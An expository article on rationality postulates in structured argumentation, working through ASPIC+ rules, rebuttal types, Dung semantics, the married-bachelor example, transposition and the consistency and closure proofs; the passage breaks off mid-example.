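# Rationality postulates for structured argumentation and how far they constrain the choice of semantics

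## How rules become arguments and arguments become accepted conclusions

Structured argumentation is a way of drawing conclusions from information that may conflict. It belongs to nonmonotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, traces the approach to work that the philosopher John Pollock and the AI researcher Ronald Loui published in 1987. Such a system chains rules into arguments, identifies which arguments conflict, and selects sets of arguments that can be accepted together. The conclusions of the selected arguments are its output.

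Rationality postulates are minimum requirements for the accepted conclusions. For example, the conclusions should contain no contradiction, and unrelated information should not affect them. Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed the first postulates in 2007. Much of the later work concerns ASPIC+, which is a framework for specifying systems, since the user still has to choose a language, a set of rules and a preference ordering. In the closely related assumption-based argumentation, only assumptions can be attacked.

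### Rules and arguments

The tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives an example that needs two kinds of rule. We saw John in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. The inference from the park to London has no exceptions, but the inference from seeing John to his being there can fail because people sometimes misperceive things. Jan then reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, and witnesses usually tell the truth. We later learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend, with a reason to lie.

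A strict rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, has no exceptions, so anyone who accepts all the antecedents must accept the consequent ψ. A defeasible rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, supports ψ unless there is a successful counterargument. *Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) illustrates a strict constraint with a budget under which, if we buy X and Y, we cannot also buy Z. Some researchers have objected to Caminada that even such rules have exceptions if one looks hard enough (for example, one could steal Z). Caminada answers that a strict rule can be seen as a defeasible rule whose exceptions lie outside the subject under discussion.

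Either kind of rule may have no antecedents at all. Then "→ c" states a fact and "⇒ a" states a presumption. With a soup in place of Caminada's bare letters, one of the chapter's small rule sets looks like this:

- → listed (the menu lists the soup as vegetarian)
- ⇒ chicken (the soup presumably contains chicken)
- chicken → meat
- listed ⇒ ¬meat

Construction starts from the rules without antecedents, each of which is already an argument. After that, whenever there are arguments for all the antecedents of some rule, putting the rule on top of them makes a new argument. The soup rules yield exactly four:

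- A₁: ⇒ chicken
- A₂: A₁ → meat
- B₁: → listed
- B₂: B₁ ⇒ ¬meat

The conclusion of an argument is the consequent of its top rule, so the conclusion of A₂ is "meat". An argument's subarguments are all the arguments inside it, including itself, so those of A₂ are A₁ and A₂. An argument is strict if it contains no defeasible rule, and defeasible otherwise. B₁ is strict. A₂ is defeasible even though its top rule is strict, because A₁ contains the defeasible presumption about chicken.

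In this set-up, new rules can add arguments but never remove them. The behaviour is nonmonotonic because some of the new arguments may be counterarguments.

Prakken's version of ASPIC+ also has a separate knowledge base, divided into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which an opponent can attack directly. Prakken calls this attack undermining. Caminada's version has no knowledge base and uses rules with empty antecedents instead.

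### Undercutting and the two kinds of rebuttal

The case of John contains two kinds of counterargument. Jan's report supports a conclusion incompatible with ours. The discovery that Jan has a reason to lie removes the support that Jan's testimony provided, but gives no information about where John was.

That second kind of attack is an undercut. To express undercuts, the system names a defeasible rule with a formula in the language that means "this rule applies". An argument undercuts another if it concludes the negation of the name of a defeasible rule the other uses. Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. Let r name the rule "looks red ⇒ is red". If a red light is shining on the object, there is an argument for ¬r, which undercuts the argument that the object is red, though the object may still be red.

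A rebuttal goes against a conclusion. Argument A rebuts argument B on a subargument B′ if A and B′ have contradictory conclusions and B′ is open to this sort of attack. The literature has two main accounts of when B′ is open:

- Restricted rebut: the top rule of B′ must be defeasible.
- Unrestricted rebut: B′ must contain at least one defeasible rule, at the top or anywhere below.

In the soup example, A₂ concludes "meat" and B₂ concludes "¬meat". A₂ rebuts B₂ under both the restricted and unrestricted definitions of rebuttal, since a defeasible rule produced "¬meat". A strict rule produced "meat", so B₂ does not rebut A₂ under the restricted definition, but it does under the unrestricted one because A₂ rests on a presumption.

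The intuition behind restricted rebut, according to Modgil and Prakken (2018) in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, is that the truth of a deductive step's antecedents guarantees the truth of its conclusion, so anyone who disputes the conclusion must dispute something earlier. For example, a guest who doubts that there is meat in the soup should argue that there is no chicken in it. The intuition behind unrestricted rebut is that a conclusion is as open to doubt as whatever went into it. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, side with critics who find restricted rebut counter-intuitive in a dialogue. They use gen-rebuttal, an attack that is even more general than unrestricted rebut and can target several subarguments at once.

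An argument attacks another only through its final conclusion. Suppose one argument concludes that Tweety, a penguin, does not fly, and a longer argument extends it with a rule to conclude that Tweety has no wings. Only the shorter argument attacks the claim that Tweety flies. Modgil and Prakken point out that if extensions like the longer argument also counted, every attacker would give rise to further attackers, and there would be infinitely many if the strict rules included all of classical logic.

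Even unrestricted rebut requires the attacked subargument to be defeasible. Suppose strict rules alone lead from a kitchen certificate to "¬meat", and a defeasible rule then leads from "¬meat" to "suitable for Ann". The whole argument is defeasible, but an argument for "meat" does not rebut it, because the subargument for "¬meat" is strict.

### From attack to defeat

Conflicting arguments need not be equally strong, so ASPIC+ distinguishes an attack, which records a conflict, from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. A rebuttal of B on its subargument B′ succeeds unless the attacker is strictly weaker than B′. The attacker is compared with B′, where the conflict lies, rather than with B as a whole. Prakken reports that frameworks that ignore where an argument is attacked can violate consistency in cases where ASPIC+ satisfies it.

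Undercuts succeed regardless of preferences. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already encodes a preference for not drawing a certain inference, so weighing the undercutter against the inference would mean overruling that preference with its opposite. An opponent can still rebut the undercutter, and preferences apply to that rebuttal as usual.

ASPIC+ permits any ordering of arguments, but users normally start from an ordering of the defeasible rules and lift it to arguments. That takes two decisions. The first is which rules to compare:

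- Weakest link compares all the defeasible rules in the two arguments.
- Last link compares only the last defeasible rules. If the top rule is defeasible, it is the only one; if it is strict, one goes down each branch until a defeasible rule turns up.

*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) still lists these two among the most popular lifting principles.

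Since both may yield sets with several rules, the second decision is how to compare sets. Let Γ and Γ′ be non-empty sets of defeasible rules:

- Elitist: Γ is weaker than Γ′ if some rule in Γ is strictly weaker than every rule in Γ′.
- Democratic: Γ is weaker than Γ′ if every rule in Γ is strictly weaker than some rule in Γ′.

A non-empty set is always weaker than the empty set, and the empty set is never weaker than any set, so strict arguments rank highest. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose Γ has rules of strength 1 and 4, and Γ′ has rules of strength 2 and 3. Γ is weaker on the elitist comparison because its rule of strength 1 is weaker than both rules in Γ′. Γ′ is weaker on the democratic comparison because both its rules are weaker than the rule of strength 4 in Γ.

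Caminada's chapter defines both comparisons with "at most as strong as" and derives the strict version afterwards. Starting from a non-strict ordering can affect whether results hold. Modgil and Prakken report in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* that Sjur Dyrkolbotn found a counterexample to their earlier results, which relied on non-strict orderings of sets, and that an erratum restated the conditions with strict ones.

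Prakken illustrates the choice of link with a snoring professor in a university library. There are three defeasible rules:

- d₁: snores ⇒ misbehaves
- d₂: misbehaves ⇒ access denied
- d₃: professor ⇒ ¬access denied

The rules' order of strength is d₁ < d₃ < d₂. Prakken also ranks the two facts, that this person snores and that this person is a professor. If both facts are certain, only the rules matter, and the four combinations give the following results.

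| Principle | Rules for denial | Rules against denial | Weaker argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last link, elitist | d₂ | d₃ | against denial | access denied |
| Last link, democratic | d₂ | d₃ | against denial | access denied |
| Weakest link, elitist | d₁, d₂ | d₃ | for denial | access not denied |
| Weakest link, democratic | d₁, d₂ | d₃ | against denial | access denied |

Some writers favour last link here because they think the real conflict is between the two rules about access and the weakness of d₁ is irrelevant. Prakken then gives an example with the same form and ordering but different content: people born in Scotland are usually Scottish, Scots usually like whisky, and fitness lovers usually do not. In this case, doubt about the first step does seem to weaken everything that follows from it, and elitist weakest link gives the more plausible answer.It is therefore common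 to recommend last link for legal and other normative rules and weakest link for reasoning about facts. This advice rests on intuitions about examples like these, and the definitions do not require it.

### Which arguments stand together

The arguments and the defeat relation between them now form a directed graph. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) showed how to evaluate such a graph without using the arguments' internal structure. Here, a semantics is a rule that selects sets of arguments, called extensions, from the graph.

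The key notion is defence. A set E defends an argument X if, for every argument that defeats X, some member of E defeats that argument in turn. X is then acceptable with respect to E. The rest follows in a few steps:

- E is conflict-free if no member of E defeats a member of E.
- E is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- E is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
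- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that no other complete extension properly contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it.
- A semi-stable extension is a complete extension for which the set, taken together with everything it defeats, is maximal.

The same family includes the ideal extension, which is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, and the eager extension, which is the largest admissible set contained in every semi-stable extension. All extensions in this family are complete, hence the name "complete-based semantics".

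In the 2018 paper, Modgil and Prakken prefer to define "conflict-free" by attacks instead of defeats, because two arguments with incompatible content remain incompatible even if preferences stop the attack from succeeding. The two definitions lead to the same evaluation under certain conditions.

One example has five arguments, P, Q, R, S and T. P and Q defeat each other, and Q also defeats R. R, S and T form a cycle in which R defeats S, S defeats T, and T defeats R.

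Eleven sets are conflict-free, counting the empty set, but only four are admissible: ∅, {P}, {Q} and {Q, S}. The set {P, S}, for instance, is not admissible because R defeats S, and neither P nor S defeats R. {Q} is not complete because it defends S, by defeating S's only defeater, R, but does not contain S. The other three admissible sets, ∅, {P} and {Q, S}, are the complete extensions.

The grounded extension is the smallest of these, ∅. One can also find it by collecting the arguments that nothing defeats, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until nothing changes. If C defeats B and B defeats A, with no other defeats, this procedure first yields {C} and then {A, C}. Each of the five arguments has a defeater, so here the procedure yields ∅.

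The preferred extensions are {P} and {Q, S}. Only {Q, S} is stable, since Q defeats P and R, and S defeats T, so the set and the arguments it defeats cover the whole graph. For the same reason, {Q, S} is the only semi-stable extension. The set {P} defeats only Q and leaves R, S and T in their cycle, where accepting any one of them leads to a contradiction within three steps.

Stable and semi-stable semantics give different results if we add a sixth argument, U, that defeats itself and has no other connections. No conflict-free set can contain U, and nothing else defeats it, so no stable extension exists. The semi-stable extension is still {Q, S}. According to *Semi-Stable Semantics* by Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne, a finite graph has at least one semi-stable extension, and whenever a stable extension exists, the semi-stable extensions are exactly the stable ones. Every graph has exactly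 one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension.

### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When a semantics yields several extensions, we need a further criterion to decide what to believe. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. The results for the original five arguments are as follows.

| Semantics | Extensions | Sceptical | Credulous |
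|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | ∅, {P}, {Q, S} | none | P, Q, S |
| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Preferred | {P}, {Q, S} | none | P, Q, S |
| Stable | {Q, S} | Q, S | Q, S |
| Semi-stable | {Q, S} | Q, S | Q, S |
| Ideal | ∅ | none | none |
| Eager | {Q, S} | Q, S | Q, S |

Prakken regards the sceptical and credulous attitudes as complementary. A judge deciding on guilt has to reason sceptically, while a software agent with two conflicting goals is better off picking one and achieving it.

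Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. In another of Prakken's graphs, A and B defeat each other, both defeat C, and C defeats D. The grounded extension is empty, but the preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}. D is sceptically accepted because it is in both extensions, where either A or B defends it by defeating C.

Because different arguments may support the same formula, there is one more choice to make in defining when a conclusion is accepted. Brigt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that Rykkje is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that Rykkje is Norwegian. Each nationality gives an argument that Rykkje likes ice skating. Each preferred extension contains one of these arguments, but neither argument is in both extensions. The conclusion is therefore sceptically accepted if the definition requires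 only some argument for it in each extension, but not if it requires the same argument in every extension. Prakken gives both definitions and treats them as different senses in which a conclusion can be justified.

Each semantics selects arguments by their place in the graph of defeats, without regard to their conclusions, so it does not by itself guarantee that the accepted conclusions make sense together.

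## The married bachelor example and the postulates of consistency and closure

Six rules can produce accepted conclusions that cannot all be true. Caminada and Amgoud presented such a case, "Married John", in *An Axiomatic Account of Formal Argumentation* (2005) and used it again in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (2007), which gave the consistency and closure postulates their usual form. In Caminada's later wording, John wears a ring, so he is presumably married. He is also a regular at nightclubs, so he is presumably a bachelor. By definition, married people have a spouse and bachelors do not.

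- → ring
- → clubs
- ring ⇒ married
- clubs ⇒ bachelor
- married → spouse
- bachelor → ¬spouse

These rules yield six arguments:

- A₁: → ring
- A₂: → clubs
- A₃: A₁ ⇒ married
- A₄: A₂ ⇒ bachelor
- A₅: A₃ → spouse
- A₆: A₄ → ¬spouse

There are no preferences, so every attack is a defeat. A₃ and A₄ do not attack each other, because "married" and "bachelor" are different atoms and neither is the negation of the other. Only A₅ and A₆ have contradictory conclusions.

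Under unrestricted rebut, A₅ and A₆ defeat each other, since both rest on a defeasible rule. Nothing defeats the other four arguments, so the grounded extension is {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄} and its conclusions are "ring", "clubs", "married" and "bachelor". Accepting "married" requires accepting "spouse", which is not among the conclusions. Adding what follows from them by the strict rules would make the set inconsistent, because it would then contain both "spouse" and "¬spouse".

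Under restricted rebut, A₅ and A₆ cannot attack each other because both conclusions come from strict rules, so there are no defeats. The grounded extension therefore contains all six arguments, and its conclusions include both that John has a spouse and that he does not.

Another choice of semantics would not help. With no defeats, the set of all six arguments is the only complete extension, so every complete-based semantics selects it. Under unrestricted rebut there are two preferred extensions, one with A₅ and one with A₆, but both contain A₁ to A₄ and so still support the conclusions "married" and "bachelor". Caminada and Amgoud observe that under almost all the semantics they know of, undefeated arguments belong to every extension. The problem lies in the graph, where A₃ and A₄ have no counterarguments although intuitively they should.

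### The postulates

To state the postulates, let P be a set of formulas. Its closure under the strict rules, Cl(P), is the smallest set that contains P and also contains the consequent of any strict rule whose antecedents it contains. Let Concs(E) be the set of conclusions of the arguments in E. Then, for every extension E:

- Direct consistency: there is no ψ such that Concs(E) contains both ψ and ¬ψ.
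- Closure: Cl(Concs(E)) = Concs(E).
- Indirect consistency: there is no ψ such that Cl(Concs(E)) contains both ψ and ¬ψ.
- Subargument closure: if E contains an argument, it contains all the subarguments of that argument.

The 2005 paper has two postulates, consistency and "closeness", and the 2007 paper separates direct from indirect consistency. The approach was modelled on belief revision, where researchers already used a set of postulates known as AGM to judge methods for changing beliefs.

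The two versions of rebuttal fail on John in different ways:

| Rebuttal | Direct consistency | Closure | Indirect consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | holds | fails | fails |
| Restricted | fails | holds | fails |

Direct consistency and closure together imply indirect consistency, because Cl(Concs(E)) equals Concs(E) by closure, and Concs(E) contains no contradiction by direct consistency. Indirect consistency implies direct consistency, because Concs(E) is part of its own closure, but it does not imply closure. For example, if a system accepted "married" but omitted "spouse" and drew no conclusions about bachelors, its output would not be closed, but it would remain free of contradiction after the strict rules were applied.

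Subargument closure rules out accepting that John has a spouse without also accepting the step it rests on, that John is married. The 2007 paper proves that its system has this property but does not list it as a postulate, while *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) puts it first in a list of four. It is easy to satisfy because any argument that defeats a subargument of A also defeats A. A complete extension that defends A therefore defends the subargument too, and so contains it.

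Caminada and Amgoud require consistency and closure of the overall output as well as of each extension. They count a formula as justified if every extension contains some argument for it, which is the more permissive of the two definitions in the example of the Dutch or Norwegian skater. Under this definition, the overall output satisfies both postulates if every extension does. For closure, if the antecedents of a strict rule are conclusions of every extension, then so is the consequent, because each extension is closed. A credulous output can be inconsistent even when every extension is consistent, because two extensions can contradict each other.

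If closure fails, users have to derive conclusions that the system should have supplied. If indirect consistency fails, they cannot safely derive those conclusions, because applying two rules that everyone accepts to the outputs "married" and "bachelor" leads to a contradiction. This is a strong reason to want indirect consistency. The case for closure is less secure, and the lottery paradox has led some researchers to weaken that postulate.

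Caminada and Amgoud argue that a program can work by query, so closure does not require it to compute every consequence of what it accepts. It builds only the arguments that bear on the formula in question, and for grounded, complete or preferred semantics it need not compute all the extensions.

### Earlier systems and their definitions of defeat

Caminada and Amgoud found the problem in ASPIC, a system they had helped to develop and the predecessor of ASPIC+. Donald Nute's defeasible logic gives essentially the same result: John is both married and a bachelor, and whether he has a spouse is undecided.

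Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's system of 1997 avoids this result through a broader definition of rebuttal. There, two arguments conflict if one can extend them with strict rules until their conclusions contradict each other. A₃ extends to "spouse" and A₄ to "¬spouse", so A₃ and A₄ conflict. But a strict rule may need antecedents from several arguments. Take the budget under which buying X and Y excludes buying Z, and suppose that we have already bought Z and have one defeasible reason to buy X and another to buy Y:

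- → z
- ⇒ x
- ⇒ y
- x, y → ¬z

Neither x nor y alone is enough to trigger the last rule, so extending a single argument with strict rules never contradicts another argument. The system therefore accepts x, y and z, and we exceed the budget.

Defeasible logic programming (DeLP), by Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari, handles both the John and budget examples. It treats two arguments as conflicting if their conclusions, together with the strict rules, lead to a contradiction. Caminada and Amgoud's counterexample uses a strict rule with four antecedents, b, c, e, f → ¬g, where g is a fact. One chain of defeasible rules leads to b and then c, and another leads to e and then f. No two of these four conclusions produce a contradiction, so DeLP accepts all four along with g. DeLP does not use Dung's semantics, which is further evidence that the semantics does not cause the inconsistency.

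Each of these definitions covers only conflict between the conclusions of two arguments, but a strict rule can make any number of conclusions jointly incompatible. A definition that handles one example can therefore fail on another with a longer rule. DeLP's designers have since partly conceded this point. In *A Comparative Study of Some Central Notions of ASPIC+ and DeLP*, Garcia, Prakken and Simari (2019) find DeLP's definitions intuitively appealing but accept that they may not fully satisfy closure and indirect consistency. They also find special cases in which DeLP's definitions do better than ASPIC+'s.

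### Transposition

Caminada and Amgoud's remedy is to add strict rules. If married people always have a spouse, someone without a spouse is not married, but the original rules don't allow that inference.

The general operation is transposition. A transposition of the strict rule φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ swaps one antecedent with the consequent and negates both:

φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, ¬ψ, φᵢ₊₁, …, φₙ → ¬φᵢ

A set of strict rules is closed under transposition if it contains every transposition of every rule in it. The transpositions of the budget rule x, y → ¬z are z, y → ¬x and x, z → ¬y. In propositional logic, all three rules correspond to the disjunction ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z, and each has a different disjunct as its consequent. A rule with k antecedents has at most k transpositions, so the number of added rules stays manageable. A rule without antecedents has none.

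John's case needs two new rules, ¬spouse → ¬married and spouse → ¬bachelor. They produce two new arguments:

- A₇: A₅ → ¬bachelor
- A₈: A₆ → ¬married

Under restricted rebut, A₇ defeats A₄ because A₄'s conclusion, "bachelor", comes from a defeasible rule. A₇ therefore also defeats A₆ and A₈, which contain A₄. For the same reason, A₈ defeats A₃, A₅ and A₇. Only A₁ and A₂ now have no defeaters, and they defend no other arguments. The extensions are as follows.

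| Semantics | Extension | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {A₁, A₂} | ring, clubs |
| Preferred | {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₅, A₇} | ring, clubs, married, spouse, ¬bachelor |
| Preferred | {A₁, A₂, A₄, A₆, A₈} | ring, clubs, bachelor, ¬spouse, ¬married |

All three sets of conclusions are consistent and closed. A cautious reasoner concludes only that John wears a ring and goes to nightclubs, while a credulous one can also choose between concluding that he is married and concluding that he is a bachelor. Caminada and Amgoud prove that combining transposition with restricted rebut guarantees consistency and closure for complete-based semantics in general, provided the strict rules do not contradict one another.

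The type of rebuttal still matters. Under unrestricted rebut, the two new rules repair the grounded extension, but A₃ can now defeat A₈ in return, and A₄ can defeat A₇. The set {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄} therefore defends itself, and some preferred extensions still contain arguments that the same person is married and a bachelor.

Transposition also solves the problem of long rules without a new definition of defeat. One transposition of the rule with four antecedents is b, c, e, g → ¬f. The arguments for b, c and e now combine with the fact g into a single argument for ¬f, so an ordinary rebuttal between two arguments is enough to capture the conflict.

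Caminada argues that adding these rules is faithful to the user's theory, because the original rules already contained them implicitly. That is convincing for definitions such as "married people have a spouse". Adding more than transpositions can do harm, however. Caminada and Amgoud also consider adding everything that follows from the strict rules in classical logic, including rules such as p, ¬p → ¬q. Such rules turn any dispute about p into an argument against an unrelated q and so threaten non-interference.

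Another option is to build the backward step into the semantics. Cramer and Friese record attacks and also record which arguments support another through a strict rule. If the supported argument is rejected and all but one of its supporters are accepted, the remaining supporter must be rejected too, unless another supporter is weaker. In John's case, accepting A₅ means rejecting A₆, and therefore also A₄, the only argument that supports A₆.

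### Closure as right weakening

Closure has a counterpart in the general study of nonmonotonic logic. Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, classified such logics by the rules that their consequence relations obey. Write α |~ β for "β is a consequence of α", where the consequence may be defeasible. Right weakening is the following rule:

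if α → β holds and γ |~ α, then γ |~ β

Right weakening allows one to replace a conclusion with anything that follows from it. Li, Oren and Parsons (2016), in *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning*, read γ |~ α to mean that adding γ to the knowledge base makes α a justified conclusion. They prove that an argumentation framework satisfies closure if and only if this relation satisfies right weakening for strict rules. For instance, if "married" is justified and married → spouse is a strict rule, then by right weakening "spouse" is justified too.

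If the strict rule is replaced with a defeasible rule α ⇒ β, right weakening fails in ASPIC+. It should fail, because if ¬β is an axiom, no argument for β can succeed, however well supported α is. Direct consistency, which requires that if α |~ β, then not α |~ ¬β, does not follow from any of the rules that Li and colleagues consider, so they have to state it as an additional rule.

The correspondence makes closure look less like a special demand on argumentation, because right weakening is also a rule of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's system C, which describes the weakest kind of reasoning they regard as a genuine logic. ASPIC+ as a whole is weaker than system C. Among other things, it violates reflexivity (α |~ α), because an added premise is not justified if an axiom contradicts it.

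### Systems without strict rules

A system that treats every rule as having exceptions has no strict rules. Li and Parsons, in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*, study such a version of ASPIC+, in which arguments can attack any premise, conclusion or rule. Closure holds trivially because there are no strict rules to apply. Indirect consistency becomes the same as direct consistency, which holds because any two arguments with contradictory conclusions attack each other and at least one attack succeeds. These results hold under all of Dung's standard semantics.

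The postulates no longer exclude a married bachelor if the defeasible rules married ⇒ spouse and bachelor ⇒ ¬spouse replace the strict rules in the original example. A₅ and A₆ then defeat each other, and the grounded conclusions are again "ring", "clubs", "married" and "bachelor". This set now satisfies every postulate because the formal theory has no strict rule linking marriage to having a spouse.

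Li and Parsons argue that users lose nothing by giving up strict rules. Their translation starts from an ASPIC+ theory already closed under transposition, turns its strict rules into defeasible rules of the highest priority, and ranks arguments by weakest link. They conclude that the translated theory has the same justified conclusions as the original, and illustrate this with grounded semantics. This holds for John's case under grounded semantics, where both versions yield only "ring" and "clubs". Under preferred semantics, the two versions differ. In the translated theory, A₃ and A₈ are equally strong and defeat each other, as do A₄ and A₇, so there is a preferred extension in which John is married, has a spouse and is a bachelor. The original theory, with restricted rebut, has no such extension.

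## ASPIC+: transposed strict rules and attacks on defeasible steps only

Caminada and Amgoud's result about transposition and restricted rebut covered a simplified system whose only preference was for strict arguments over defeasible ones. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, extended the result to richer preferences and to attacks on premises, and Modgil and Prakken later revised the conditions. According to their theorem, every complete extension satisfies direct consistency, indirect consistency, closure and subargument closure if four conditions hold:

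- Applying the strict rules to the axioms never produces a contradiction.
- The set of strict rules is closed under transposition or under contraposition.
- The system uses restricted rebut.
- The ordering of arguments is "reasonable", which excludes certain patterns of failed attacks.

A fifth condition, well-formedness, matters only for systems in which conflicts can run in one direction.

The first condition is unavoidable because, if the strict rules and axioms alone produced arguments for both c and ¬c, nothing could attack either argument, and every complete extension would contain both. The restriction on rebuttals has a parallel in systems that use only classical logic, where only an argument's premises are fallible. Modgil and Prakken report that only two of the seven definitions of attack studied for such systems satisfy consistency under every semantics considered, and in both,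 an attack targets an individual premise.

### Reasonable orderings

Write X ≺ Y for "X is strictly weaker than Y". A strict continuation of some arguments is an argument that combines them and adds nothing except strict rules and axioms. Modgil and Prakken call an ordering reasonable if it meets three requirements:

- An argument without defeasible rules or ordinary premises is stronger than any argument that has some, and is not weaker than any argument.
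- A strict continuation of a single argument is neither weaker nor stronger than that argument.
- For any finite set of arguments C₁, …, Cₙ, let Dᵢ be a strict continuation of all of them except Cᵢ. Then Dᵢ ≺ Cᵢ does not hold for every i.

The budget example shows why the third requirement is needed. Suppose that we have bought nothing yet and have a defeasible reason to buy each of X, Y and Z:

- ⇒ x
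- ⇒ y
- ⇒ z
- x, y → ¬z, together with its transpositions x, z → ¬y and y, z → ¬x

Any two of the arguments for buying something can now be combined into an argument against buying the third thing. Suppose each reason has a reliability of 0.9 and an argument's strength is the product of the reliabilities of its defeasible rules. Each combined argument then has a strength of only 0.81 and fails to defeat its target, which has a strength of 0.9. No argument is defeated, so the only complete extension contains x, y and z together with their negations. The third requirement excludes this seemingly sensible ordering, because at least one of the three attacks has to succeed.

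The two definitions of "conflict-free" also give different results in this example. If a conflict-free set must contain no attacks, even failed ones, the theory has no complete extension under the multiplying ordering, because every argument is acceptable but the set of all arguments contains attacks. The two definitions agree under the theorem's conditions, which exclude this ordering.

Weakest link and last link are both reasonable, with either the elitist or the democratic comparison. To see why in the budget example, suppose that the rule for z is a minimal one, meaning that neither of the other two is strictly weaker. The argument against z uses the rules for x and y. On the elitist comparison, it is weaker than its target only if at least one of those rules is strictly weaker than the rule for z, and on the democratic comparison only if both are. Neither is, so the attack on z succeeds.

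The general result covers any strict partial order on sets in which, if a union of several sets is weaker than Γ, at least one of those sets is weaker than Γ. Multiplication lacks this property, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is less than 0.9 although neither factor is. Where the property holds, suppose that Dᵢ ≺ Cᵢ for every i. Some other argument in the set is then weaker than C₁, another is weaker than that one, and so on. Because the set is finite, the chain must return to an earlier argument, which would then be weaker than itself, and a strict partial order rules this out.

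The consistency and closure postulates therefore don't determine whether to use the weakest-link or last-link principle, or elitist or democratic comparisons. Dung has proposed separate axioms for preferences. According to *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, the ordering need not be reasonable in a theory with no strict rules and no axioms, because there are no strict rules to combine separate arguments into an attack on another argument.

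### Why the accepted conclusions are consistent

The proof assumes that an admissible set E contains an argument A for c and an argument B for ¬c, and derives a contradiction. Caminada gives a sketch that leaves preferences aside:

1. The strict rules are consistent, so at least one of the two arguments is defeasible. Say it is A.
2. Starting from c, go down each branch of A until a defeasible rule turns up. Call the subarguments that end in these rules A₁, …, Aₙ and their conclusions a₁, …, aₙ. Only strict rules lead from these conclusions to c.
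3. Choose one of the subarguments, Aᵢ. Since a₁, …, aₙ lead strictly to c, contraposition ensures that ¬c and the other conclusions lead strictly to ¬aᵢ. B supplies ¬c. Combining B with the other subarguments therefore gives a third argument, D, for ¬aᵢ.
4. A defeasible rule produced aᵢ, so D rebuts Aᵢ. Without preferences the rebuttal succeeds, and D defeats A, which contains Aᵢ.
5. E is admissible and so defends A. It must contain an argument C that defeats D.
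6. C can attack D only at a defeasible step, and every defeasible step in D comes from A or B. C therefore defeats A or B.
7. A, B and C all belong to E, so E is not conflict-free. This contradicts the assumption that E is admissible.

If the top rule of A is itself defeasible, there is only one subargument to consider, A itself, and B serves as D.

In John's case, suppose E contains A₅, which concludes "spouse", and A₆, which concludes "¬spouse". The last defeasible step in A₅ concludes "married". Applying the strict rule ¬spouse → ¬married to A₆ gives A₈, which defeats A₅ at that step. To defend A₅, E must contain an argument that defeats A₈, and the only candidate other than A₈ itself is A₇, which concludes "¬bachelor". But A₇ also defeats A₆, because A₆ relies on the claim that John is a bachelor.

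Step 6 depends on restricted rebut. Under unrestricted rebut, C could attack D's final conclusion, ¬aᵢ, without attacking A or B. In particular, Aᵢ could attack D in return.

With preferences, D may be too weak to defeat Aᵢ. In that case, the third requirement on orderings guarantees a replacement. Take the set containing Aᵢ and the subarguments of D that end in its last defeasible rules. D is a strict continuation of every member except Aᵢ, and D ≺ Aᵢ by assumption. Under a reasonable ordering, such attacks cannot fail for every member of the set, so some other argument, F, built from Aᵢ and all but one of these subarguments of D, defeats the one left out. F's defeasible steps also all come from A and B, so the rest of the proof works with F in place of D. The proof also relies on ASPIC+ comparing an attacker with the subargument it attacks, because an argument that defeats F at some step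 then also defeats A or B at the same step.

### Why the conclusions are closed

The proof of consistency assumes only that the set of arguments E is conflict-free and defends its members, so admissibility is enough. Closure requires E to be complete.

Suppose E is complete and contains arguments A₁, …, Aₙ for all the antecedents of a strict rule. Applying the rule to them gives a new argument A. No argument can attack the new step, so any argument that defeats A must defeat one of A₁, …, Aₙ. E defends each of these, and therefore defends A. Since a complete extension contains everything it defends, E contains A, and the rule's consequent is among E's conclusions.

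An admissible set can defend an argument without containing it. In John's case after transposition, {A₃, A₇} is admissible because A₇ defeats A₈, which defeats both members. Its conclusions are "married" and "¬bachelor". They do not include "spouse", which follows from "married" by a strict rule, because the set leaves out A₅.

Indirect consistency then follows for complete extensions. Caminada observes that it also holds for admissible sets, although closure does not. It holds because every admissible set is contained in a complete extension, and if the larger set's conclusions stay consistent under the strict rules, so do the smaller set's.

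The proofs assume only that an extension is complete, so every complete-based semantics satisfies the postulates. Stable semantics satisfies them vacuously when a theory has no stable extension. A user whose theory meets the conditions therefore needs another reason to choose among these semantics, such as whether the system should withhold judgement on John's marriage or offer both possibilities. The theorem does not cover semantics whose extensions need not be complete, and some of these violate closure.

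### Transposition, contraposition and self-contradiction

S ⊢ φ means that strict rules alone lead from the formulas in S to φ, in one or more steps. Contraposition requires that if S ⊢ φ, then replacing any formula s in S with ¬φ gives a set S′ such that S′ ⊢ ¬s. Transposition applies a similar requirement to each strict rule separately. Prakken (2010) shows that neither implies the other in general.

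A shortened version of his first counterexample needs only two strict rules and their transpositions:

- penguin → bird
- penguin, bird → feathered

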